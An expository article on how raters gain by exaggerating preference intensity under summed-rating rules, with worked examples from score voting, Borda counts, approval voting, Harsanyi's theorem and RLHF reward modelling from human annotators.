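# Strategic exaggeration of preference intensity when ratings are added up, in voting and in AI feedback

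## Ratings, utilities and what it means to add them up

Strategic exaggeration of preference intensity means reporting a stronger preference between options than one has, in order to change a decision based on added or averaged ratings. Voting theorists know it from elections where voters score candidates. It also concerns AI developers, who collect judgements from many people and combine them into one training objective.

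Suppose three people rate three chatbot answers, A, B and C, from 0 to 10. A developer adds up the ratings and trains the chatbot to imitate the answer with the highest total.

| Rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Omar | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Lena | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 18 | 13 |

Answer B wins. Ruth likes A best, and she gave it a 7 because she found it good but not outstanding. Then she works out that if she changes the 7 to a 10, A will win by 19 to 18. Her opinion of the answers and her ranking of them stay the same, but she now claims a gap of five points between A and B when she felt a gap of two. Whether that claim is false, and in what sense, depends on what ratings measure.

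### Order, distance and the free unit

An ordinal report gives only an order, such as that A is better than B. A cardinal report also shows how much better, using a number or a grade. Ruth's ratings are cardinal. If the developer had asked her only which answer was best and which was worst, her report would have been ordinal.

Scores that show only the order of options cannot be meaningfully averaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options. One pair has ordinal scores of 2 and 4, and the other has 0 and 5, so the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

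Decision theorists use a person's choices between gambles to measure how far apart options are in that person's preferences. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The theorist offers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the chance of Cardiff until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They represent a person's choices between gambles in the sense that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the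 average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances).

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok must get 4, because 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. The new scale is u′ = 4u + 1, and it implies the same choice between any two gambles as the old one. The same is true of every scale of the form u′ = au + b, as long as a is greater than zero. The ratio of one gap to another is the same on all these scales, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But the size of the unit changes with a, and no choice the traveller makes could reveal it.

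For one person this is harmless. The trouble starts when someone adds two people's numbers. Give the traveller a companion with the opposite taste:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, scale u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Traveller, scale u′ | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Companion | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum with u | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Sum with u′ | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

Bangkok has the highest sum on one scale and Cardiff on the other, although the traveller's preferences are identical in both. The multiplier of 4 causes this change, since the added 1 raises all three cities equally. Even if two travellers share the order of the cities and the chance of 3/4, the cities could range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other.

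Ruth's honest ratings of 7, 5 and 0 place B five sevenths of the way from C to A. Ratings of 10, 5 and 0 place it halfway, which implies that she would trade B for a coin toss between A and C. She would refuse that trade, so the second report is false whatever unit we choose. But if the form had allowed 14, 10 and 0, she could have doubled her effect on the totals without misreporting any of her choices between gambles. We can call that an exaggeration only if we have a unit that she shares with Omar and Lena.

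Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, call the missing assumption interpersonal unit comparability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each person i may have a private constant bᵢ, but everyone must share the same multiplier a. If each person has their own multiplier, the sum of utilities has no definite value to maximise. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern field, held that comparison of utilities between people "has no meaning". Amartya Sen answered that a planner who ranks policies by welfare may need such comparisons, even where a ballot could not collect them. Grades have the same weakness, since an A from a lenient grader may be weaker praise than a B from a tough one.

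The best-known argument for adding utilities is John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955. It says that a social preference that obeys the axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent whenever every individual is, must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to justify weighted sums in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. But the theorem does not supply the weights, and doubling a person's weight has the same effect as doubling all of that person's utility numbers. Sen and John Weymark also objected that nothing in the theorem connects von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi on that point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, denying that the notion of well-being has a precise quantitative content of its own. Whoever is right,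 the scale of each person's utilities has to be set some other way, usually by a convention such as range normalization, which rescales each person's numbers so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1.

### Additive rules and honest reports

An additive rule takes a number rᵢ(x) from each rater i for each option x and picks the option with the highest total r₁(x) + … + rₙ(x). Averaging gives the same winner if everyone rates every option. The standard example in elections is score voting, also called range voting, in which voters give each candidate a number from a set range. Social welfare is the corresponding sum (or average) of true utilities, u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x), measured in a chosen common unit. An additive rule maximises social welfare if every rating equals the rater's true utility, but the people who run the count see only the ratings.

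A report is pivotal if it changes which option wins. Ruth's 10 was pivotal because B led by only two points. If B had led by nine, no ratings she gave could have put A ahead, because she could raise A by at most three points and lower B by at most five.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write f for the rule, r₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except i, and r′ᵢ for any false report. Then the requirement is

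uᵢ(f(uᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(r′ᵢ, r₋ᵢ))

for every rater, every possible uᵢ, every r′ᵢ and every r₋ᵢ, with expected utilities in place of utilities if the rule involves chance. This is a severe standard. A single set of ratings at which a single person gains is enough to disqualify a rule, and the table of chatbot answers disqualifies the sum of ratings from 0 to 10. A dictatorship meets the standard trivially: the dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else's report matters.

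### Overstating, burying and reversing

Ruth overstated a gap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, a voter does this by raising one grade and lowering another. Five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. Candidate A leads with a mean of 2.6, C has 2.4 and B has 1.8. One voter's honest grades are 3 for C, 2 for A and 0 for B. If this voter instead gives C a 4 and A a 1, the two means trade places and C wins. The ballot still ranks the candidates C, A, B, so checking only the order would not reveal the exaggeration.

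A rater can also give a rival option the lowest rating. Voting theorists call this burying. *Strategic voting and nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) defines it as worsening one candidate's rank or rating so that another will win. If Ruth had left A at 7 and cut B from 5 to 0, B would have fallen to 13 points and A would have won with 16. She would have been claiming that B is as bad as C, although she thinks B is a decent answer and C is worthless.

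Reversing an order goes further, since the report then contradicts even the rater's ranking. Green-Armytage illustrates this with a stylised version of the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush is the first choice of 49% of voters, Al Gore of 48% and Ralph Nader of 3%, and Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. If everyone votes for their favourite, Bush wins. If Nader's supporters vote for Gore, Gore wins with 51%, but their ballots rank him above Nader, whom they prefer. Green-Armytage calls this compromising, which means raising a candidate's rank or rating to make that candidate win. Some theorists see little harm in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowding and van Hees call such manipulation sincere because the voters really do prefer the compromise candidate to the one who would otherwise have won.

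How a voter can misreport depends on the ballot. A ranked ballot has no numbers to exaggerate, so a voter who wants a wider gap between two options has to place other options between them. With four options, the Borda count gives 3 points for first place, then 2, 1 and 0, and adds up the points from all the ballots. In one example, a voter whose true order is y, x, z, w submits x, y, w, z. This widens the gap between x and z on that ballot from one point to three, and x wins instead of z. The voter had to reverse two pairs of options to get an effect that, on a rating form, would take only a more extreme number. Someone who compares only two options at a time has even fewer ways to misreport, and can misstate a strict preference only by naming the wrong option or calling a tie.

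### How feedback becomes a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of fitting chatbots to human preferences, annotators typically see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the two stages of training that follow. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score, so that the scores make the annotators' choices as likely as possible. They then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices by putting the chance that a person prefers response y to response y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(a) = eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ). A reward difference of 0 means a 50% chance, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Fitting this formula to the annotators' choices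 turns ordinal reports into cardinal scores, because the more often people choose y over y′, the higher the reward model scores y relative to y′.

This makes sense for one person who wavers between two close options, but a crowd can produce the same percentage without anyone wavering. If 73 annotators in 100 always choose y and the other 27 always choose y′, the fitted difference is again about 1, whether the 27 mind a little or a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference, while real annotators differ in values, expertise, attention and consistency.

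Pluralistic reward learning drops that assumption and trains one system on people who disagree. Raters then resemble voters, because one chatbot has to serve them all and each report can pull it towards one person's view at the expense of another's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators, users and red-teamers (people who probe a model for failures) as an "electorate" that may have reasons to steer the model once its members understand how developers combine their answers. The comparison is imperfect, because a paid annotator may never use the product or learn what becomes of the ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive labelers alongside strategic and ideologically motivated ones.

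Exaggerating a preference also requires having one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations don't express a settled opinion. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Shifts this large can occur without anyone rating strategically, so a skewed average is weak evidence of exaggeration.

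Some researchers propose estimating each person's or group's preferences separately and then combining them. In the version that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, person n has a list of weights θₙ on the features of a response, and that person's utility for the response is the weighted sum of its features. Adding up people's utilities then amounts to averaging their lists of weights. This is an additive rule in which each person reports a whole reward function, and the unit of each report is again arbitrary. A person who reports 4θₙ instead of θₙ ranks every pair of responses the same way but contributes four times as much to the average.

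## The incentive to overstate when reported utilities are added

Three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, must choose between two options, X and Y. Each names the option they prefer and writes a number for how strongly they prefer it, and the option with the larger total wins. Assume that all three measure strength of preference in the same unit. Ann prefers X by 1, while Ben and Cal each prefer Y by 0.7. If all three report honestly, Y wins by 1.4 to 1 and also has the higher social welfare.

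Then Ann writes 5 and X wins. Ben and Cal find out and answer in kind.

| | Ann, for X | Ben, for Y | Cal, for Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Y wins, 1.4 to 1 |
| Ann overstates | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | X wins, 5 to 1.4 |
| Ben and Cal answer | 5 | 3 | 3 | Y wins, 6 to 5 |
| Ann answers | 20 | 3 | 3 | X wins, 20 to 6 |

### The argument and its premises

The classic argument against choosing by added utilities is that everyone is in Ann's position. It has five premises:

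1. The rule adds up the numbers that raters report.
2. Nobody can check the true unit behind a rater's numbers.
3. The rater cares which option wins.
4. The rater has some chance of being pivotal.
5. Overstating costs the rater nothing.

With two options, it follows that a larger number is never worse for the rater than an honest one, and is sometimes better. Let s be the lead that everyone else's reports give Y over X, which is 1.4 if Ben and Cal are honest. If Ann reports d, X wins whenever d is greater than s (leaving ties aside). Write v for her true gap. Compared with a certain win for Y, her expected gain is

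v × P(s < d).

The probability can only rise as d rises, so Ann should write the largest number she can. She doesn't need to know what Ben and Cal will write.

Her true gap v multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which d is best. Someone who prefers X by 0.01 has the same best report as someone who prefers it by 100. If everybody reasons this way, the organiser learns which side each person is on but not how much they care, which is what the numbers were meant to measure.

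### With no upper limit, and with one

If the form allows any number and each option has at least one supporter, the bidding in the table has no equilibrium, which is game theorists' term for a set of reports where nobody could do better by changing only their own. If X is ahead, Ben can make Y win by raising his number by more than X's lead. If Y is ahead, Ann can do the same for X. If the totals are level, either side gains by adding a little.

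There is no equilibrium even if the voters choose their numbers at random. Whatever lotteries Ben and Cal use, Ann can write a number so large that X wins with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. Ben can do the same for Y, whatever lotteries Ann and Cal use, but X and Y can't both be almost certain to win.

Now suppose the largest number the form allows is M. If Ann, Ben and Cal each write M for the option they prefer, Y wins by 2M to M, the same result as a show of hands. Raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 would not help Ann, because Ben and Cal would write larger numbers too.

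In this example the head count happens to pick the right option. If Ann's true gap were 2, X would win by 2 to 1.4 on honest reports, but Y would still win if everyone exaggerated to the limit. A lukewarm majority would then beat a minority that cares a great deal, and the organiser could not tell from the forms.

The economist Claude Hillinger favours rules that let voters score every option freely on a fixed scale, but in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005) he acknowledges that voters have a strong incentive to use the entire scale when there are only two candidates. (With three or more options, the best report is less obvious because a rater also has to decide where to put the middle ones.) In *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting* (2004), he argues for giving everyone's scale the same endpoints so that all voters have the same power over the outcome.

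That equality is only in how much influence each voter could have. If Ann writes 10 on a form that stops at 10, and everyone else is honest, she outweighs 14 people who each prefer Y by 0.7, since their numbers add up to only 9.8. The totals amount to a head count only when everybody exaggerates. When only some people do, they gain influence at the expense of honest voters.

People don't always need to go to the limit. If Cal knew that Ann and Ben had both written 10, any number above zero would be enough for Y to win, so Cal might as well be honest. People are drawn towards M because they don't know how close the result will be.

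### What happens if a premise fails

The argument depends on the reports being added. If the rule used the median report instead, Ann's move from 1 to 5 would not change the result, because the median would still be 0.7 in favour of Y.

It also depends on nobody being able to check the numbers. If Ann, Ben and Cal ran three branches of a firm and reported how much money each branch would lose, an auditor could check the books and correct Ann's figure. There are no such records for utilities. Choices between gambles reveal only the ratio of one utility gap to another, and with two options there is only one gap, so these choices couldn't expose Ann's exaggeration. The amount she would pay to get X might be a clue, but a rich person may pay more than a poorer person despite having a weaker preference.

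A rater who doesn't care which option wins, as may be true of some paid annotators, has no reason to overstate but also no particular reason to be accurate.

If Ann instead wants the best result for the group, she wants X to win only if her gain of 1 is greater than s, the amount the others lose. If Ben and Cal are honest, reporting 1 gives her that result. Reporting 5 would change the winner only when s is between 1 and 5, and the group would then be worse off, so she does best by reporting honestly.

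Even if Ann is unselfish, she has reason to report honestly only if she accepts the others' reports as the measure of their welfare. Suppose her true gap is 2, so that X is better for the group, and she expects Ben and Cal to triple their numbers to 2.1 each. If she reports 2, Y wins by 4.2 to 2. If she also triples her number, X wins by 6 to 4.2. A well-meaning person who expects others to exaggerate therefore has a reason to do the same. So does one who thinks Ben and Cal are wrong about what is good for them.

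Assuming self-interest when designing a voting rule doesn't require believing that people are usually selfish. David Hume held that in politics we must suppose every man a knave, while admitting that this is false in fact. A designer may only want the rule to withstand a few knaves, and on an unlimited scale a single knave who exaggerates enough can decide the result.

The chance of being pivotal matters in a similar way. If Ann has no chance of changing the result, she gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Suppose a thousand other raters put Y ahead by 400. With a limit of 10, she can't change the result, but without a limit she could write 401 and win. The premise about pivotality therefore holds almost automatically on an unlimited scale, since a rater who can write a large enough number can overturn any lead. With a limit, it depends on how close the contest is.

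The premise that overstating has no downside is the easiest to doubt, because many people dislike lying, even on an anonymous form. Let c be how much Ann dislikes overstating, in the same units as her gap v, and let p be the amount by which overstating raises her chance of winning. She overstates if p × v is greater than c. If p is one in a thousand and c is 0.01, a person with a gap of 1 expects to gain only 0.001 and stays honest, while a person with a gap of 50 expects to gain 0.05 and lies. Even a slight reluctance to lie can therefore keep most people honest in a large group, though it has the least effect on those with the most at stake. It has much less effect on an unlimited scale, where exaggerating enough can bring p close to 1.

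In a 2004 paper, Hillinger was more hopeful, concluding that free scoring on a fixed scale is largely immune to strategic voting. He assumed that voters prefer to vote sincerely and that they like to vote for a winner. The first assumption implies that voters lose something by lying, and much of the conclusion depends on it. We cannot tell from analysing the rule whether voters really feel this way, and strongly enough, because that is a question about their behaviour.

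### From honest electors to false signals

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) trace discussion of strategic voting back to Pliny the Younger in ancient Rome and Ramon Llull in the Middle Ages. Concern about overstated numbers in particular is harder to find in the early texts than one might expect.

Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom the Borda count is named, presented his ideas on elections to the Academy of Sciences in 1770 and published them in 1784. De Grazia (1953) translated the memoir in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*. Borda argued that if an elector ranks B between A and C, we have no reason to think B is closer to one than to the other, so we should treat the two gaps as equal. He also argued that a given place should have the same value on every ballot because all electors are equal. These assumptions fix the size of every gap, so voters have no number to inflate.

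Borda's well-known reply to his critics, that his ballot was made only for honest people, comes from later reports; the memoir contains no remark about honest voters. The lecture slides *La pensée politique francophone* quote the reply alongside a complaint by the statesman Pierre Daunou, who reviewed the voting system of the French Institute in 1801. Daunou had seen electors there help their favourite by putting his most dangerous competitors at the end of their lists.

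The slides give an example with 21 electors and 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place. Thirteen electors rank the candidates A, B, C and eight rank them B, A, C, so A wins by 55 points to 50. If the eight move A below C, A drops to 47 and B wins, although 13 of the 21 electors prefer A. This tactic, called burying, requires the eight to report a false order. Daunou also noticed that the points show where an elector ranks each candidate but do not measure how much the elector prefers one to another. He kept this complaint about missing information on intensity separate from the complaint about abuse.

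Pierre-Simon Laplace described a situation closer to Ann's in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined giving each voter an urn with infinitely many balls. The voter takes out a number of balls for each candidate in proportion to the candidate's merit, and the candidate with the largest total wins. This is an additive rule with no upper limit, but Laplace used it only to work out how many points each place in a ranking should get. Suppose a voter gives the first of three candidates 300 balls and the other two smaller numbers in order of rank. If every such pair of numbers is equally likely, the second candidate gets about 200 balls on average and the third about 100. This gives the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, which matches the points Borda had proposed.

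Laplace assumed that voters rank the candidates in good faith, but he warned that private interests sometimes lead a voter to put the most formidable rival last, which gives mediocre candidates too great an advantage. Societies that had tried the method had given it up. Like Daunou, he warned about false rankings, but he didn't point out that a voter with an endless supply of balls could take out more.

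The problem returned in economics as an incentive to understate. Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) is a mathematical account of how much a society should spend on goods that everybody shares. To find the right amount, a government would have to know how much each person values the good. But if it also uses the answers to set each person's tax, "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". People gain by claiming too little interest because a high number raises their tax, whereas Ann claims too much because she pays nothing for a high number. Samuelson thought the difficulty was general, and wrote of the "fatal inability" of any decentralised market or voting mechanism to find the optimum.

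William Vickrey's 1960 article *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules* has a section on "Strategic misrepresentations of preferences", followed directly by one on social welfare functions based on cardinal utility. Barberà and colleagues count Vickrey among the early contributors to the study of strategic voting, and say that Arrow mentioned the subject without analysing it. They date its thorough analysis from Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, who proved that every non-trivial voting rule for more than two options is open to manipulation if voters may have any preferences. The argument about added utilities applies even with two options, where an ordinary majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie.

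### Why meaningless sums are a separate problem

People who reject adding utilities often object that comparing one person's utility with another's has no meaning, which is a separate problem from the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a pill lets everyone feel how their own preferences compare in strength with other people's. After taking it, Ann knows that her gap is 1 and Ben's is 0.7, in a unit they share. The sum now has a meaning, but Ann still gains by writing 5. Now suppose there is no shared unit, but a truth serum keeps everyone from lying. Ann's honest answer could be 5 as easily as 1, so the sum has no definite value.

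Ann has an incentive to write a larger number even if no true number exists, because writing a 5 changes the winner either way.

Arrow's case against adding utilities did not involve lying. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article that introduced his impossibility theorem, he asked how to get from "a set of known individual tastes" to a social decision. If the tastes are known, nobody can misreport them. He also assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics. According to Wikipedia's article *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, he later called his dismissal of rated ballots a mistake and accepted that his theorem does not apply to them. That concession does not weaken the incentive argument, which does not rely on the theorem.

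Hillinger defends adding scores against the objection that the sums are meaningless. He points out that any decision that isn't unanimous has winners and losers, and so implies a comparison of their gains and losses. A common voting scale at least makes that comparison explicit. This may be a good reason to add scores, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to report them honestly.

The two problems can still produce the same numbers on the ballot. In an example that Hillinger quotes from Arrow's later book, which uses range normalization, two people give x a 1, y a 0.9 and z a 0. A third gives y a 1, x a 0.5 and z a 0. Option y wins by 2.8 to 2.5. If z, which everybody ranks last, is removed and the numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 again, the first two people give x a 1 and y a 0, the third does the reverse, and x wins by 2 to 1. Nobody in the example lies, yet removing z changes the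 winner, which Arrow found unacceptable. Hillinger replies that scores on a fixed scale need no rescaling, so y would keep its lead. That is true if the voters are sincere, but once only x and y are left, each voter who wants to win has a reason to give their favorite a 1 and the other a 0. If all three do this, x again wins by 2 to 1.

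## How a fixed rating scale limits overstating and produces extreme ratings

Ann's bidding war was possible only because the form had no upper limit. An organiser can prevent one by printing a fixed scale on the form, or by letting people write any numbers and then rescaling each person's numbers to run from 0 to 1, which is called range normalization. Either way, nobody gains by multiplying all their numbers by ten, because the printed scale doesn't allow the larger numbers and rescaling cancels the multiplication.

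### Bounded forms and rescaled reports

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* recommends it as a correction to the plain sum. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms and proved that no other rule satisfies them. They mainly gave up independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's choice between x and y should depend only on how its members rank x and y. They argue that if preferences are our only evidence, we can compare how strongly two people prefer x to y only by seeing where each places x and y among other options, so the group's choice has to take those options into account.

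Rescaling also changes how much each person counts. Here are the chatbot ratings of Ruth, Omar and Lena again, after range normalization:

| Rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Lena | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.71 | 1.6 |

Lena's original ratings of 6, 5 and 7 spanned only two points of the scale, while Ruth's spanned seven. After rescaling, both sets of ratings span the whole scale, and answer C, Lena's favourite, has gone from a distant last place to a close second. We can't tell from Lena's ratings whether she was nearly indifferent between the answers, in which case rescaling exaggerated her preferences, or she tends to use a narrow range of the scale, in which case rescaling corrected for that.

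Ruth's old trick of rating the answers 10, 5 and 0 now backfires. Her ratings rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers B's total to 1.5, so C, the answer she likes least, wins. But Lena, who prefers A to B, can still gain by exaggerating. If she rates A at 7 instead of 6, her rescaled score for A rises from 0.5 to 1 and A wins with 2 points. This changes only her rating of the option between her best and worst, and neither a printed scale nor rescaling prevents it.

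### Why middle scores move to the ends

Suppose a rater called Dora has utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, and rates them on a scale from 0 to 1. She has no reason to give A less than 1 or C more than 0. Her honest score for B is 0.6, but a different score might serve her better.

Her form matters only if two options are nearly level at the top. Let p(i, j) be the chance that options i and j are in contention, measured as the chance that a one-point difference between them on her form changes which of the two wins. If she gives them scores s(i) and s(j), with s(i) the higher, she changes the winner from j to i with probability p(i, j) × [s(i) − s(j)], and gains u(i) − u(j) when she does. Compared with not voting at all, her expected gain is the sum over all pairs of

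p(i, j) × [s(i) − s(j)] × [u(i) − u(j)].

The formula ignores three-way ties and assumes that her chance of changing the winner is proportional to the difference between the scores she gives A and B. The second assumption is reasonable in a large group. If B's lead over A could be anything from zero to several hundred points, the chance that it is below 0.6 is about 60% of the chance that it is below 1.

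Each score enters the sum only after multiplication by a constant. So if we plot Dora's expected gain against her score for B, we get a straight line with slope

p(A, B) × [u(B) − u(A)] + p(B, C) × [u(B) − u(C)].

Unless a straight line between 0 and 1 is flat, it is highest at one of its ends, so Dora should give B either 0 or 1. If the line is flat, an honest 0.6 is as good as any other score.

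Which of the two applies depends on the race. The table below compares three ballots in two situations. In one, all three pairs are equally likely to be in contention (p = 1/3 each). In the other, A and B are the frontrunners, with p = 0.8 for that pair and 0.1 for each of the others.

| Scores for A, B, C | Equal chances | A and B ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 0.507 | 0.264 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.533 | 0.160 |
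| 1, 0, 0 | 0.467 | 0.420 |

With equal chances, Dora does best to claim that B is as good as A, which gains her about 5% over an honest ballot. If A and B are ahead, she gains about 59% by claiming that B is as bad as C, which is her best choice even though her opinion of B is the same.

The table also shows that if Dora gives B a 1 when the real contest is between A and B, she does much worse than if she had been honest. On these assumptions, an extreme score is still at least as good as a middle one, even for someone who has little idea of how the race stands and might want to hedge, because the straight line also applies to her average guess. But the gain may be too small to outweigh even a slight dislike of lying. If the chance that any pair is within reach is one in 10,000, Dora's 59% gain is worth 0.0000156 of the distance between her best option and her worst.

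### Where raters draw the line

Rearranging the slope gives Dora's rule for B. She should give it a 1 if u(B) is greater than

p(A, B) / [p(A, B) + p(B, C)].

This threshold is 0.5 when the chances are equal and 0.89 when A and B are ahead. With more options, a rater compares each option's utility with the average utility of its rivals, giving the most weight to the rivals that option is most likely to compete with.

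A rating form that everyone fills in with only zeros and ones is an approval ballot, so we can use results on approval voting to work out where strategic raters would set the cutoff. *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024) considers a voter who knows nothing about the other voters and so has no reason to think any pair of candidates more likely than another to tie for first. This voter should approve every candidate whose utility is above the average for all the candidates. The result requires only this symmetry between candidates, not a particular model of how other people vote. Dora's average is 0.53, and B is above it, so she should approve B.

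Voters who have seen a poll can use a different rule. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, assumed that voters know the expected scores and that each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. As the electorate grows, some ties become overwhelmingly more likely than others, and any other candidate's most likely tie is with the expected winner. A rational voter therefore approves everyone she prefers to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner too if she prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up. Laslier proved that this is the unique best ballot when the electorate is large enough and the expected scores put one candidate clearly first and another clearly second.

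If Dora expects A to win and B to come second, she approves only A. If she expects C to win, she approves both A and B, whether B is worth 0.6 to her or 0.06. In each case, one of the two chances is negligible compared with the other, so her threshold moves to 0 or 1 and every utility in between falls on the same side of it. The number of people who approve B then depends on how people rank the options and which one they expect to win.

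Laslier also proved that if one candidate would beat every other in a two-way majority vote, voters who follow the rule elect that candidate. Many people would welcome this, but it means that a lukewarm majority can again beat a minority that cares a great deal.

The same extreme scores follow without utilities if we assume that raters want to minimise regret. Suppose a rater ranks the options and has some idea of how likely each pair is to finish in the top two. After the count, she wishes she had given 1 to whichever of the top two she prefers and 0 to the other, and her regret is the total distance between those scores and the ones she gave. Expected regret is linear in each score, so the best scores are again 0 and 1. She should give an option 1 if it is more likely to be the top-two option she prefers than the one she likes less.

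In this model, a rater's best strategy may reverse part of her true order. Suppose she prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to S, and is almost sure that the top two will be either P and Q or R and S. Her best ratings are 1 for P and R and 0 for Q and S, which puts R above Q. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, gives a political version that he traces to Steven Brams. Two liberals are expected to get about equal support, as are two conservatives, but nobody knows which pair will get more. The best ballot gives a 1 to one candidate from each pair, even if the voter prefers both liberals to both conservatives.

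Reversals like this help a voter only if she has unusual beliefs about which contests are likely. If the four utilities are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the two contests within camps are equally likely, and so are the four contests between camps, the reversal stops helping her once the chance of a contest between a liberal and a conservative exceeds about 10%. Smith proved that with three candidates a voter never needs to reverse an order, and that with any number of candidates she never needs to give her favourite less than the maximum. In his simulations with four and five candidates, the best possible ballot improved on a simple honest threshold by only about 0.1%.

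### Why a finer scale makes no difference in a large electorate

When all raters are strategic, each one's best ratings depend on what the others do. *Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) proved that even then, in large elections, a richer scale doesn't lead the group to outcomes it couldn't reach with a coarser one.

Their theorem is about extremal ballots, which don't treat all the options alike and aren't weighted averages of other ballots that the rule allows. A form with three options and a scale from 0 to 10 can be filled in 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 ways. Only six of these ballots are extremal, namely those that give each option either 0 or 10 without giving all three the same score. Dora's honest ballot of 10, 6 and 0 is not extremal, because it equals 60% of the ballot 10, 10, 0 plus 40% of 10, 0, 0.

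Two additive rules are strategically equivalent if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. Every equilibrium under one rule then has a counterpart under the other with the same likely winners, supported by the same beliefs about close races. Approval voting has the same six extremal ballots as rating from 0 to 10, with 1 in place of 10, so it is equivalent to that rule and to rating from 0 to 1,000.

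The proof uses the straight line again. Suppose 100 people like Dora all give B a 6 in some equilibrium. A 6 can be a best reply only if the line is flat, so all of them would be just as happy with a 0 or a 10. If 60 of them switch to 10 and 40 to 0, B still gets 600 points from the group. All the totals stay the same, so nobody else has a reason to change their ballot. Repeating this for every group that uses middle scores produces an equilibrium with only 0s and 10s.

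Strategic voters may therefore still give middle scores, but allowing those scores doesn't change who can win. Nuñez and Laslier also quote Dhillon and Mertens, who expected that under their own rule, relative utilitarianism, people would give every option a 0 or a 1, except perhaps in very small groups. The rule would then become approval voting.

The theorem depends on Roger Myerson and Robert Weber's model of large elections, in which all voters share the same beliefs about which races are close and vote to get the best expected result. It compares equilibria in this model, so it does not cover an electorate in which some voters give sincere ratings and others do not.

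### Small groups

In a small group, the ratings on one form can be large compared with the differences between totals. Dora's chance of changing the winner then moves in jumps as she adjusts her ratings.

Smith gives an example in which ratings run from 0 to 1. The voter's utilities are 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. She knows that the other voters' totals for A, B and C are either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2), but not which.

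| Her scores for A, B, C | Winner in the first case | Winner in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A | C |
| 1, 1, 0 | B | B |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A | B |

If the two cases are equally likely, each of the extreme ballots gives her an expected utility of 5, while the honest one gives her 7.5. She must score B above 0.1 for B to beat C in the second case, and below 0.9 for A to stay ahead in the first. Any score for B between those limits would therefore do as well as the honest one.

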